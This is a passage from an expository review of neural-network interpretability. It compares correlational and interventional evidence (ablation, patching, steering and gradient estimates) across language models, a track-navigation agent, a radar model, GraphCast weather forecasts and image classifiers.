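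Resampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because two values can each be normal but never occur together. For example, in the three-unit network, $h_2-h_3$ always equals $h_1$, but changing one of the units breaks this equality.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an ablation really pushes a unit. They work with pairs of inputs, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single fact. If the unit's value is $a$ on the first input and $a'$ on the second, then setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

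$$
\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\qquad \Delta=a'-a .
$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the other statement. Suppose a unit is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. On the true statement, setting the unit to the midpoint, 5, gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) gives a dose of −5. Zero ablation therefore produces a signal for "false" five times as strong as any real one, rather than deleting the information. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the correct signal.

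The dose in mean ablation is close to 0 on average, but it can still be large for pairs whose two values hardly differ. With a standard ablation, the researcher therefore doesn't choose the dose, which varies from input to input.

Clamping a unit, or holding its value fixed, can fail for a similar reason. When Wu and colleagues clamped the single neurons most selective for a concept, the output got worse and the concept did not appear, although directions across many units did produce it. They did not establish whether unnatural values caused this. In one representative model, the neurons' selectivity had also fallen from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 when they measured it on new examples.

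### Backups and counterweights

Even a natural replacement value can give a misleadingly small effect if later layers compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport a baseball player played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

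One study compared two measures of a layer's effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output changes the score of the model's preferred answer when all other layers are held at their original values. The total effect also includes everything that later layers do in response. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because breaking one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

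Part of the reason was that a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suggested teaches networks to keep backups.

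A small example from McGrath and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of response. Let $x$ normally equal the input $u$, and let the output be $y=x+f(x,u)$. In the case they call erasure, $f=-x$, so the second term always cancels the first. In self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x=u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero. Setting $x$ to zero has no effect on the output in either case, but only self-repair has a mechanism that switches on.

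Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair in language models is mostly the removal of a subtraction that was already there. Suppose one unit adds 10 to an answer's score and a later unit always subtracts 70% of that, for a net contribution of 3. Ablating the first unit removes both the 10 and the −7, so the score drops by only 3. The score would also drop by 3 if the later unit were instead a backup that stayed idle until the first unit failed completely, then added 7. Halving the first unit's output distinguishes the two cases, because the score would fall by 1.5 with the subtracting unit and by 5 with the backup.

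They ran this kind of graded test on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons by different doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later direction $r$ to the margin. They fitted a straight line,

$$
E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda ,
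$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the direction opposes the core neurons' signal and relaxes when that signal disappears.

Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, but it doesn't exclude a gentle curve.

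It is less clear whether counterweights explain the whole Hydra effect. Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task and picked directions whose output weights were linked to words such as "true" and "lie", so the share of counterweights among other directions could be quite different. Their explanation is most plausible for the late feed-forward layers in Chinchilla, which McGrath and colleagues had described as erasing. The attention layer that contributed more after an ablation could still be a real backup, and nobody has tested it with graded doses.

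On both accounts, a small effect from ablating a snow cell could mean that the cell does little, or that it does a lot and something else offsets most of the change. Measuring the direct effect as well as the total effect helps distinguish these cases.

### Copies and dormant paths

Redundancy can hide a unit's role even if no later unit compensates. Suppose ten units each contain the exact snow depth and the output is their average. Ablating one of them changes the output by a tenth of $z$, for a mean squared error of 0.01. The errors from ablating each unit separately add up to 0.1, but ablating all ten together gives an error of 1. If the output is instead the maximum of the ten, and snow depth is positive, ablating any nine doesn't change the output.

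Running the test in the other direction can reveal such copies. The researcher starts from a run in which all ten units have wrong values and restores them one at a time. If the output is the maximum of the units and the wrong values are zero, restoring any one unit brings back the right output, so each unit is sufficient although none is necessary. If the output were the minimum instead, every unit would be necessary and none sufficient.

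Steering and patching can also change the output through a unit that is normally inactive. Suppose one unit, $h_1$, equals the snow depth $z$ but does not affect the output, and another, $d$, is added directly to the output but is zero on every real input. The output depends on snow depth only through other units. On real inputs, activity along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $d$ equally is $(h_1+d)/\sqrt2=z/\sqrt2$, which correlates perfectly with snow depth. If a researcher patches this direction from an input with snow depth $z'$, both units change by $(z'-z)/2$, and the output shifts by the same amount through $d$.

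Neither part of this direction plays any role in the normal calculation, even though the result looks like excellent evidence because the direction tracks snow perfectly and moves the output the right way when patched. Patching $h_1$ alone would have no effect, and patching $d$ alone would only replace zero with zero. Checking the parts of a direction separately is therefore worthwhile. Ahmad and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether patching in real models works through dormant paths like this one.

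Plain steering can succeed with even less of a coincidence, because it only requires a direction to which the output is sensitive, such as $h_3$ in the three-unit network. Successful steering gives the researcher a way to control the output, which may be all an engineer wants. To show that the network normally uses the same path, the researcher also has to show that natural changes in the variable propagate along it.

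### A processor with a known design

In all these cases, the intervention is misleading about how much the network uses a unit. Sometimes the causal result is correct but the unit's label is still wrong. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand its design completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to it while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

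"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, and a researcher who didn't know the design might well have concluded that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need at start-up and the others did not. The lesion results were correct, but they reflected the choice of games more than the function of the transistors.

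Tuning curves did no better. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like those of neurons in visual cortex, though none of the five they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which would make the stage a confound, like the season in a river record.

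The chip differs from both a brain and a trained network. Its designers gave it few spare parts, whereas language models often tolerate the loss of many units. Starting up three games also uses only a small part of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers can come close to that with a neural network because they control its inputs completely. With the usual broad tests, though, if ablating a unit makes river forecasts fail in spring, that doesn't show that the unit represents snow specifically. It could compute something more general, such as a running total, that happens to matter most in spring.

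### When a score predicts the effect of an intervention

Since interventions on thousands of units take time, it would be convenient if correlation scores could at least predict which ones will have large effects. Guo and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They define an intervention by the change $\Delta(H)$ that it makes to the activations $H$, and estimate its average effect on the output $F$ by

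$$
\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\bigr].
$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ is how much the output changes per small change in each activation. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every unit.

The three-unit network illustrates why recordings alone generally don't determine $\alpha$. A second network could have the same three units but the output $y=h_1$. Since $h_1=h_2-h_3$ on every input, the two networks have identical activations and outputs on all data, so every correlation, probe and significance test gives the same result for both. But ablating $h_1$ doesn't change the output of the original network, while in the second network it removes the snow from the output, and ablating $h_2$ or $h_3$ has no effect.

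A researcher can regress the output on a unit's activation and use the slope to predict how changing the unit will affect the output. Guo and colleagues also prove that the error of this prediction splits exactly into three parts.

Part of the gap between a unit's regression slope and its causal effect arises because units move together in natural data but not under intervention. In the data, when $h_3$ is higher by 1, $h_2$ is also higher by 1 on average, and their effects on the output cancel. The slope from regressing the output on $h_3$ is therefore 0, but an intervention that raises $h_3$ alone lowers the output by 1.

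A second part of the gap between the regression slope and the average gradient comes from curvature. Suppose a unit is always either −3 or 3 and the output is its hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both values. The regression slope is 0.33, but the average gradient is only about 0.01. The gradient describes only small changes, and the regression slope overstates their effect by a factor of more than 30. The regression slope does correctly predict the effect of a jump from −3 to 3.

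Ablation changes a unit most where the unit is most active, so multiplying the average change in the unit by the average gradient can misestimate the effect on the output. Suppose a unit is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the output rises one-for-one with the unit on those 1% and doesn't depend on it elsewhere. Setting the unit to zero changes the output by −0.01 on average. Multiplying the average change in the unit (−0.01) by the average gradient (0.01) gives −0.0001, which is a hundred times too small.

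Guo and colleagues then measured the gap on SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features selected by a standard statistical method, $\alpha$ was typically 3 to 5% as large as the regression slope. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17 to 35%.

In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, a Gemma model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much.

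Two things somewhat weaken the contrast as evidence against correlations. First, the regressions used only the last token of each prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect but a regression prediction close to zero, nearly always because they were never active at that token. Second, a gradient measures the effect of a small push, so it should predict that effect well. But when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of them.

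The more useful result is that sets of up to ten features picked by $\alpha$ had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets picked by correlation, in every model and task. The advantage over the standard statistical method was less consistent and disappeared in one of the four models. Guo and colleagues still recommend activation-based scores for finding candidates. Computing $\alpha$ for every unit takes one backward pass per prompt, so a researcher can use it to check a whole list of candidate snow cells before deciding which to ablate.

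## Physical variables: the same units watched and changed

The true value of a physical variable is often known exactly, so researchers can rank the same units both by how closely they follow the variable and by how much altering them changes the output. Recent studies have compared the two rankings in a simulated agent on a track, a model of radar images and the weather model GraphCast. The rankings agree in some places and differ sharply in others.

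### Finding a reward on a track

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks on a task that neuroscientists give to mice. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward if it stops between positions 95 and 105. At each time step it either stops or moves forward by a random amount. The network receives the speed of the last move and, on half of the trials, a cue that switches on in the reward zone. On the other trials, it must compute the agent's position by adding up past speeds (path integration).

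Their main network has one recurrent layer of 512 units, followed by four layers that turn its activations into a decision to stop or go. They gave every unit two scores. The first was the correlation between the unit's activation and the agent's position. For the second, the displacement score, they silenced the unit on a standard constant-speed trial and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They blocked only the unit's signals to the recurrent layer, not those to the later layers, so the displacement score measures what the unit contributes to keeping track of position but does not capture any direct influence on the decision to stop.

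The two rankings differed. Many units had activations that rose or fell steadily as the agent approached the reward, and any of these could have been called a "position neuron". Yet units with similar activity could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour. To examine this, Hawes and Nolan took the 16 units that correlated best with location, all of which a correlation search would have picked out as good candidates. They divided these into the eight with higher and the eight with lower displacement scores, and silenced each group separately.

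When units were selected by displacement score, changing fewer than 2% of the network's units was enough to shift the stopping place predictably. Selecting units by their contribution to the main patterns of activity required changing more of them. This is partly to be expected, because units chosen for their effect when silenced one at a time should also have an effect as a group. Strong correlation with location did not identify the same units, which is the more informative result.

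Where the agent stops depends on the network's representation of location. Hawes and Nolan computed the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. The first two components traced a loop that mapped onto positions on the track. When they held these two components at values typical of positions far from the reward, the agent did not stop anywhere. When they held them at values typical of the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. The cue could not fully override this effect. These two directions therefore both correlate with location and affect stopping, although correlation and effect often disagree for single units. Holding the components fixed had similar effects across 92 successfully trained networks of different sizes and designs.

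Other components were important even though they carried little information about location. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance. Holding it at zero hardly affected how well a decoder could read the agent's position, but reduced rewards on trials without the cue by 93%. Unnatural activations probably don't explain this drop, because the units stayed within their usual range. The third component, which follows speed, mattered only when speeds differed from those in training, so an ablation on ordinary trials would have made it look unnecessary.

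The connections between units show why such components matter. Hawes and Nolan split the matrix of recurrent weights into 512 modes, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$
W=\sum_{i=1}^{512}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.
$$

Each mode reads the activity along direction $v_i$ and writes along direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Activity in the first two modes correlated strongly with location. With only the five strongest modes, the agent still earned more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but it needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. At half those speeds, the agent earned nothing on trials without the cue, even with 128 modes.

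The weaker modes correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step, activity in the first two modes departed from the values for the agent's true position. The full network corrected the error at the next step, but with only two modes the error remained. In a test at half speed, removing the weaker modes' input to either of the first two modes reduced rewards without the cue to zero. A researcher looking only for location would rank many of the weaker modes low, but they act somewhat like the three-unit network's $h_3$, which removed an error from the output although it contained no information about snow.

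### Speckle in radar images

In the navigation task, the variable that units follow is one that the agent needs. Radar images offer a different case, in which the variable is a kind of noise. Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground at night and through cloud, but echoes from many small reflectors interfere with each other and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. If $R$ is how strongly the ground reflects and $I$ the measured intensity, the usual model is

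$$
I=RS,\qquad S\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(L,1/L),
$$

where $S$ is a random factor with mean 1 and variance $1/L$, and $L$ is the number of independent measurements averaged.

In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) looked for units that respond to speckle in SARMAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. The network receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. They recorded 36,864 units in its encoder on 4,200 images, then examined strong responders from every layer. They classed 38 as speckle-selective because each responded more, by a set margin, to its preferred speckle stimulus than to the most similar alternative.

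These units might respond to the spatial pattern of speckle or to its unusual distribution of pixel values. With $L=1$, about 9.5% of the factors are below one tenth of the mean, but only about 0.005% are above ten times the mean. On a decibel scale, where these two departures are equally large, speckle therefore has a long tail of dark values. To separate the values from the pattern, Singh and Krishna made several matched stimuli:

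- A transplant gives speckle's pixel values to a different random image. The darkest pixel of that image receives the lowest speckle value, the next darkest receives the next lowest, and so on, so that the image keeps its own spatial order.
- A symmetric control has the same average and spread in decibels but no lopsided tail.
- Mirrored versions of the speckle and of the transplant have a bright tail in place of the dark one.

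With fine-grained speckle, the median responses of the 38 units, on a common scale, were:

| Stimulus | Median response |
|---|---|
| Clean scene | 0.49 |
| Speckle | 1.02 |
| Transplant | 1.05 |
| Symmetric control | 0.72 |
| Mirrored speckle | 0.68 |
| Mirrored transplant | 0.75 |

Of the 38 units, 37 responded more strongly to both speckle and the transplant than to the symmetric and mirrored controls. At this grain size, they respond mostly to the dark tail in the pixel values, even when the original spatial pattern is gone. "Dark-tail unit" would be a more accurate name than "speckle unit", though the spatial pattern mattered more for coarser grain.

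Singh and Krishna then tested whether correcting these units would help the network to see through the noise. They ran it on clean and speckled versions of the same synthetic scenes and copied chosen activations from the clean run into the speckled one. They judged each reconstruction by its correlation $r$ with the true values of the hidden pixels, and defined recovery as the share of the lost correlation that the copying restored:

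$$
\text{recovery}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{restored}}-r_{\text{noisy}}]}{\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{noisy}}]}.
$$

Of the 38 units, 36 remained selective when most of the image was hidden. Restoring these to their clean values made the reconstructions slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% (95% interval −4.9% to −0.1%). This may be because the selective units then indicate a clean image while the rest of the network still carries noise, but Singh and Krishna did not test that explanation.

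They had more success with 64 other units, about 2% of the first encoder layer. They chose these by multiplying the difference between each unit's clean and noisy activations by the gradient of the reconstruction score. Guo and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the effects of interventions on language models. On 72 new scenes, restoring the 64 units recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation.

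The comparison is not quite even, because the selective units were spread over all 12 layers and the others were in the layer where restoration worked best. But a follow-up with equal numbers of units outside the first layer gave a similar result. Units chosen by the gradient method recovered 18.8%, and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%.

Observation helped somewhat in finding units to restore. When Singh and Krishna chose the 64 first-layer units whose activations changed most under speckle, they recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for the gradient method on the same scenes and at most 5.1% for three random sets. A unit's preference for speckle over other stimuli was a poor guide, but the amount its activation changed under speckle was a fairly good one, although measuring that change required paired clean and noisy images.

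The 64 units seem to carry information about the particular scene. When Singh and Krishna copied in clean activations from a different scene of the same type, the recovery was −20.2%, compared with 44.4% for the correct scene, even though they had scaled the two changes to equal size. The units also mattered on clean images without speckle, where replacing their activations with averages lowered the correlation by 0.042, while six matched control sets changed it by less than 0.002.

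Restoring the 64 units might still have helped indirectly, by bringing the selective units in later layers closer to their clean values. To check, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 units while holding all 36 selective units at their noisy values. On another set of 72 scenes, speckle had reduced the average correlation from 0.951 to 0.678, and restoring the 64 units raised it to 0.801. Holding the selective units removed only 3.5% of this gain, slightly more than three control holds, which removed between −1.8% and 1.8%. Holding the outputs of three attention heads in the decoder removed 37.4%.

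This is good evidence that the improvement does not depend much on the selective units changing. It does not show that the network could work without them, because a held unit still contributes its noisy value. There was also limited change for the hold to reverse. Restoring the 64 units could not affect the three selective units in the same layer, and in later layers the changes that the hold reversed were on average 0.7% to 28.6% as large as the original restoration.

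The importance of the 64 units depended on the task. In reconstruction, restoring them recovered 28.0% of the lost correlation on manipulated images from the Sentinel-1 satellites and 35.0% on images from Capella, a commercial operator. But restoring them gave no clear improvement when the network's activations were used to classify land cover, although restoring the whole first layer did. Even for reconstruction, the practical value was modest. Singh and Krishna trained a simple model to estimate the 64 units' clean activations from noisy images, and using its estimates recovered 20.6%, less than the 47.6% recovered by averaging neighbouring pixels in the input.

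### Storm features and mesh features in GraphCast

Correlation and effect agree more clearly in GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette recognised that their SAE feature for cyclones, number 3243, might respond to something simpler, such as strong rotation at certain latitudes, so they changed its activation and let the forecast continue. They added back the part of the layer's activity that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the result.

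They started the forecast on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and multiplied the feature's activation by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step for ten days. Higher constants produced stronger predicted hurricanes. At 1.5 the hurricane grew out of control, but at the other settings it roughly kept to its normal path and weakened over land. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

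MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered hurricanes made physical sense. Around the eye of a cyclone, the force from the pressure difference approximately balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

$$
g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v^2}{r}+fv .
$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around it and $f$ the strength of the Coriolis effect. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires, so the feature influences the storm as a whole and not just one of the predicted quantities. But MacMillan and Ouellette point out that later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change, so the physical balance need not come from the feature itself.

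They did not run the same test on the two features that followed sea ice. An SAE they trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced features with yearly cycles, which is another reason to be cautious about the sea ice matches.

#### A feature tied to the mesh

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same SAE to ask whether a feature needs a physical meaning to affect the forecast. Some nodes in GraphCast's mesh have longer-range connections than others. MacMillan and Ouellette had found features that followed this mesh and called them spurious and potentially undesirable, but left open whether they hurt the forecasts.

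To identify these features, Gu and Last shifted the weather east or west by five different angles. A feature that follows the weather should move with it, while a feature tied to the mesh should stay at the same nodes. For each feature $f$ they computed

$$
s_f=\mathrm{corr}(\text{activation after shift},\ \text{stays})-\mathrm{corr}(\text{activation after shift},\ \text{follows}),
$$

where "stays" is the original activation pattern and "follows" is the same pattern moved with the weather. Six features scored at least 0.5 at every usable angle.

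Setting one of these mesh features to zero raised the global error in a two-day forecast by 19%, or 1.50 metres, averaged over six starting dates. The forecast variable was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly half its value at sea level. Ablating a feature tied to land, which covered a similar area, caused almost no additional error. A search for features that follow changes in the weather would have been unlikely to find the mesh feature, because it was active at the same nodes whatever the weather.

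Some of the 19% may come from removing the constant part of the feature's activation, which mean ablation would have left in place. Gu and Last also matched their control for coverage and connections but not for activation strength. Even so, the forecast clearly depends on something the feature supplies.

They also found that many other mesh features had smaller effects. These features may carry local signals around the globe, but in a preliminary test, ablating one of them hardly changed the effects of amplifying a storm feature.

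#### Convection and rotation

Gu and Last labelled other features by the weather where each was active. To estimate how strong a match could arise by chance, they compared each label with 127 rotated copies of the feature's pattern, a spatial version of the time-shift test. On data with no real matches, their procedure labelled only 2.7% of features. They then selected feature 2401, associated with convection (rising air), and feature 3316, associated with low-level vorticity (rotation of the air near the surface).

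For each feature, they estimated a normal activation $f_{\text{normal}}$ from days without a storm at the same place and time of year. They then changed its activation $f$ to

$$
f'=f+(\alpha-1)\max(f-f_{\text{normal}},\,0).
$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ changes nothing, $\alpha=0$ removes any activation above the feature's normal level, and values above 1 amplify the excess. This is a gentler test than setting a feature to zero, because the replacement is a value the feature takes in calm weather. Gu and Last applied this test at every step of four-day forecasts for seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, within 1,500 kilometres of each storm's starting position.

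A cyclone deepens as the pressure at its centre falls. Suppressing the convection feature reduced this deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and suppressing the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For control features that were active about as often across the globe, the median was less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the controls were only about 2% as active as the group of convection features, so suppressing them changed very little. The comparison therefore shows that suppressing just any feature doesn't produce the effect, but not whether suppressing another feature that is strongly active in the storm would.

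A worldwide average could easily miss these effects. Ablating a vorticity feature hardly changed the global error, even though suppressing such a feature near a cyclone visibly weakened the cyclone. The mesh feature had a large effect on the global score, so the ranking of features by importance can reverse depending on which outcome is measured.

GraphCast tends to predict too little deepening for rapidly intensifying storms, so amplifying the features might improve its forecasts. For the convection feature, Gu and Last tried five values of $\alpha$ from 1.25 to 3 and chose the best for each storm. The median reduction in pressure error was 51%. However, choosing the best value after seeing the results is much like choosing the best of many units.

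A fairer test sets $\alpha$ for each storm by looking only at the other six. The errors in hPa then look quite different:

| Storm | Unmodified forecast | Convection, best setting for this storm | Convection, setting chosen on other storms | Vorticity, setting chosen on other storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 |
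| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 |

When the setting was chosen on other storms, the convection feature gave a higher median error than the unmodified forecast. Five of the seven forecasts still improved, but those for Haishen and Haiyan made the storms much too deep. For the vorticity feature, the setting chosen this way was always $\alpha=3$, the highest value tested, and it reduced the error for all seven storms.

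A simple statistical correction did slightly better still. For each storm, Gu and Last added the average error in the other six forecasts to the predicted pressure, which gave a median error of 2.28 hPa. A lower error is therefore weak evidence for a feature's label. GraphCast had underestimated all of these storms, so almost anything that deepened them by a suitable amount would have helped. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used as reference data, underestimated them too. Its lowest pressures were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a smaller error means closer agreement with ERA5 but not necessarily with the real storm.

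The evidence that these features influence storm strength is much better than the evidence for what they represent. Weakening them made the predicted storms shallower, and amplifying them made the storms deeper. But convection, rotation and low pressure normally intensify together in a cyclone, and all the features affected the same outcome. In the forecast for Hurricane Ida, doubling groups of three convection or vorticity features also raised the activation of cyclone feature 3243, by up to 65%. Supporting the name "convection feature" would require an effect specific to convection, such as a change in rising air that the vorticity feature does not produce.

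A feature can also influence strength without correlating closely with it. In a different SAE, Liu and colleagues had found that information about strength was spread over hundreds of features.

### Steering simulated fluids and generated videos

Researchers can also start by comparing two physical situations, without choosing a unit or feature beforehand. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) did this in Walrus, the network in which Rosenfeld and Sonnewald had searched for enstrophy. They averaged the activations of the last processing block separately for simulations with vortices and simulations with smooth flow, then subtracted the smooth-flow average from the vortex average. Adding this difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it removed existing ones.

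Creating a vortex is better evidence than removing one. Walrus predicts how a flow changes from one step to the next, so an intervention that suppressed all change would leave a smooth initial flow smooth. That could look like removing vortices, but it could not create new ones. Similar directions made fluids mix faster or slower and made vortices form earlier or later.

The vortex direction also affected other systems. In a simulated gas, it produced more rotation along shock fronts, where one might expect real vortices. In a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals. "Spiralling" may therefore be a better label than "vorticity".

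Fear and colleagues judged most of these results by looking at the simulated fields, and they left open whether the altered flows were physically valid. Removing a vortex should flatten the pattern of high and low pressure, but in one test, subtracting the direction reversed the pattern. Averaging the direction over space fixed this but produced smaller vortices. Comparisons with random directions of the same size, and measurements of rotation in the output, would make the evidence much stronger. The experiment also doesn't show whether the feature that correlated best with enstrophy has any effect, because they changed a different layer, along a direction spread over many units.

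In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. They simulated rolling, colliding and flying objects with known physical properties and trained linear probes on the models' activations. In all three models, these probes predicted gravity and launch angle much better than probes on the input. Even for the cleanest inputs they measured, $R^2$ was 0.40 to 0.69 higher. This suggests that the models compute these quantities instead of just passing on information that was already easy to read from the input.

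Kneifl and colleagues also took the probe for a ball's rolling direction and added the probe's direction back into the activations, which could reverse the ball's motion in the generated video. This is evidence that the model uses the information about rolling direction, and it is more direct than the steering test by Joseph and colleagues, who measured the change with another probe. A high probe score for gravity shows only that gravity can be read from the activations. Kneifl and colleagues cite work by Esmati and colleagues that found a mismatch between how much can be read from a layer and how much that layer influences the output.

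In these videos, the edited variable describes the motion that the model is about to generate, so changing it changes the output in the same direction. In a network that controls movement, a variable may instead be an estimate of the current situation. Editing it then gives the network false information about its situation rather than a command. For example, holding the track agent's location components at their reward-zone values made the agent stop wherever it was, as though it had already reached the zone.

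The difference can even reverse the expected result. Suppose a robot's controller moves a gripper at a speed of

$$
k(x^{*}-\hat x),
$$

where $k$ is a positive constant, $x^{*}$ is the target height and $\hat x$ is the controller's estimate of the current height. A researcher finds units that encode $\hat x$ and adds 10 centimetres to their estimate. The gripper will now come to rest when $\hat x=x^{*}$, at which point its real height is 10 centimetres below the target. Someone who had taken the units for a height command would have expected the gripper to rise, and might wrongly conclude from its fall that they had found the wrong units.

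## Image and language models: the same units watched and changed

Units that track an image class, such as "panda", or a concept, such as positive sentiment, can also matter much less to a network's output than their activity suggests. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2018, and ablation alone did not settle it because the results depended on which outcome they measured and how many units they removed at once.

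### Class selectivity and damage

Image classifiers contain many units that respond mostly to one class. Researchers often measure this with a class selectivity index. If a unit's average activation is $\mu_{\max}$ on its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ on all the others, the index is

$$
SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.
$$

A unit's class selectivity index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 8 on pandas and 2 on everything else has an index of 0.6.

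Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared units' selectivity with the damage from ablating them. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ablating more selective units tended to do less damage (rank correlation −0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

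The index itself explains part of this. A unit that averages 0.08 on pandas and 0.02 on everything else also scores 0.6, but with the same outgoing weights it affects the next layer a hundred times less. A low-scoring unit can also provide more information about the class than a high-scoring one. With ten equally common classes, a unit that responds equally to five of them scores only 0.38 but provides one bit, while a unit that responds to a single class scores 1 and provides 0.47 bits.

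Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy can hide the damage from ablating a selective unit. They found that ablation could lower accuracy on particular classes while raising it enough on others to compensate. With ten classes, a fall of 18 points in one class and a rise of 2 points in each of the other nine cancel exactly. With 1,000 classes, one class could fall from 80% to zero and lower overall accuracy by only 0.08 points. But the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit responded to most strongly, so a unit's label did not always describe what the unit was needed for.

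Selectivity remains a weak predictor even by this fairer measure. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and the largest drop in any class, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in damage. The minus sign presumably means that the paper counts a drop as a negative change, since it describes some highly selective units as critical for individual classes and many others as unimportant. Morcos was a party to the dispute, but Zhou and colleagues preferred this measure.

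Some measures that ignore the classes may better indicate a unit's importance. Barrett and colleagues report that the summed absolute size of a unit's weights is among the best indicators. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates how much ablating the unit will matter.

Redundancy may also have hidden some of the damage from ablating single units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one group confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single ablations, but found that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they ablated many units together.

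Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided ablation by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI},
$$

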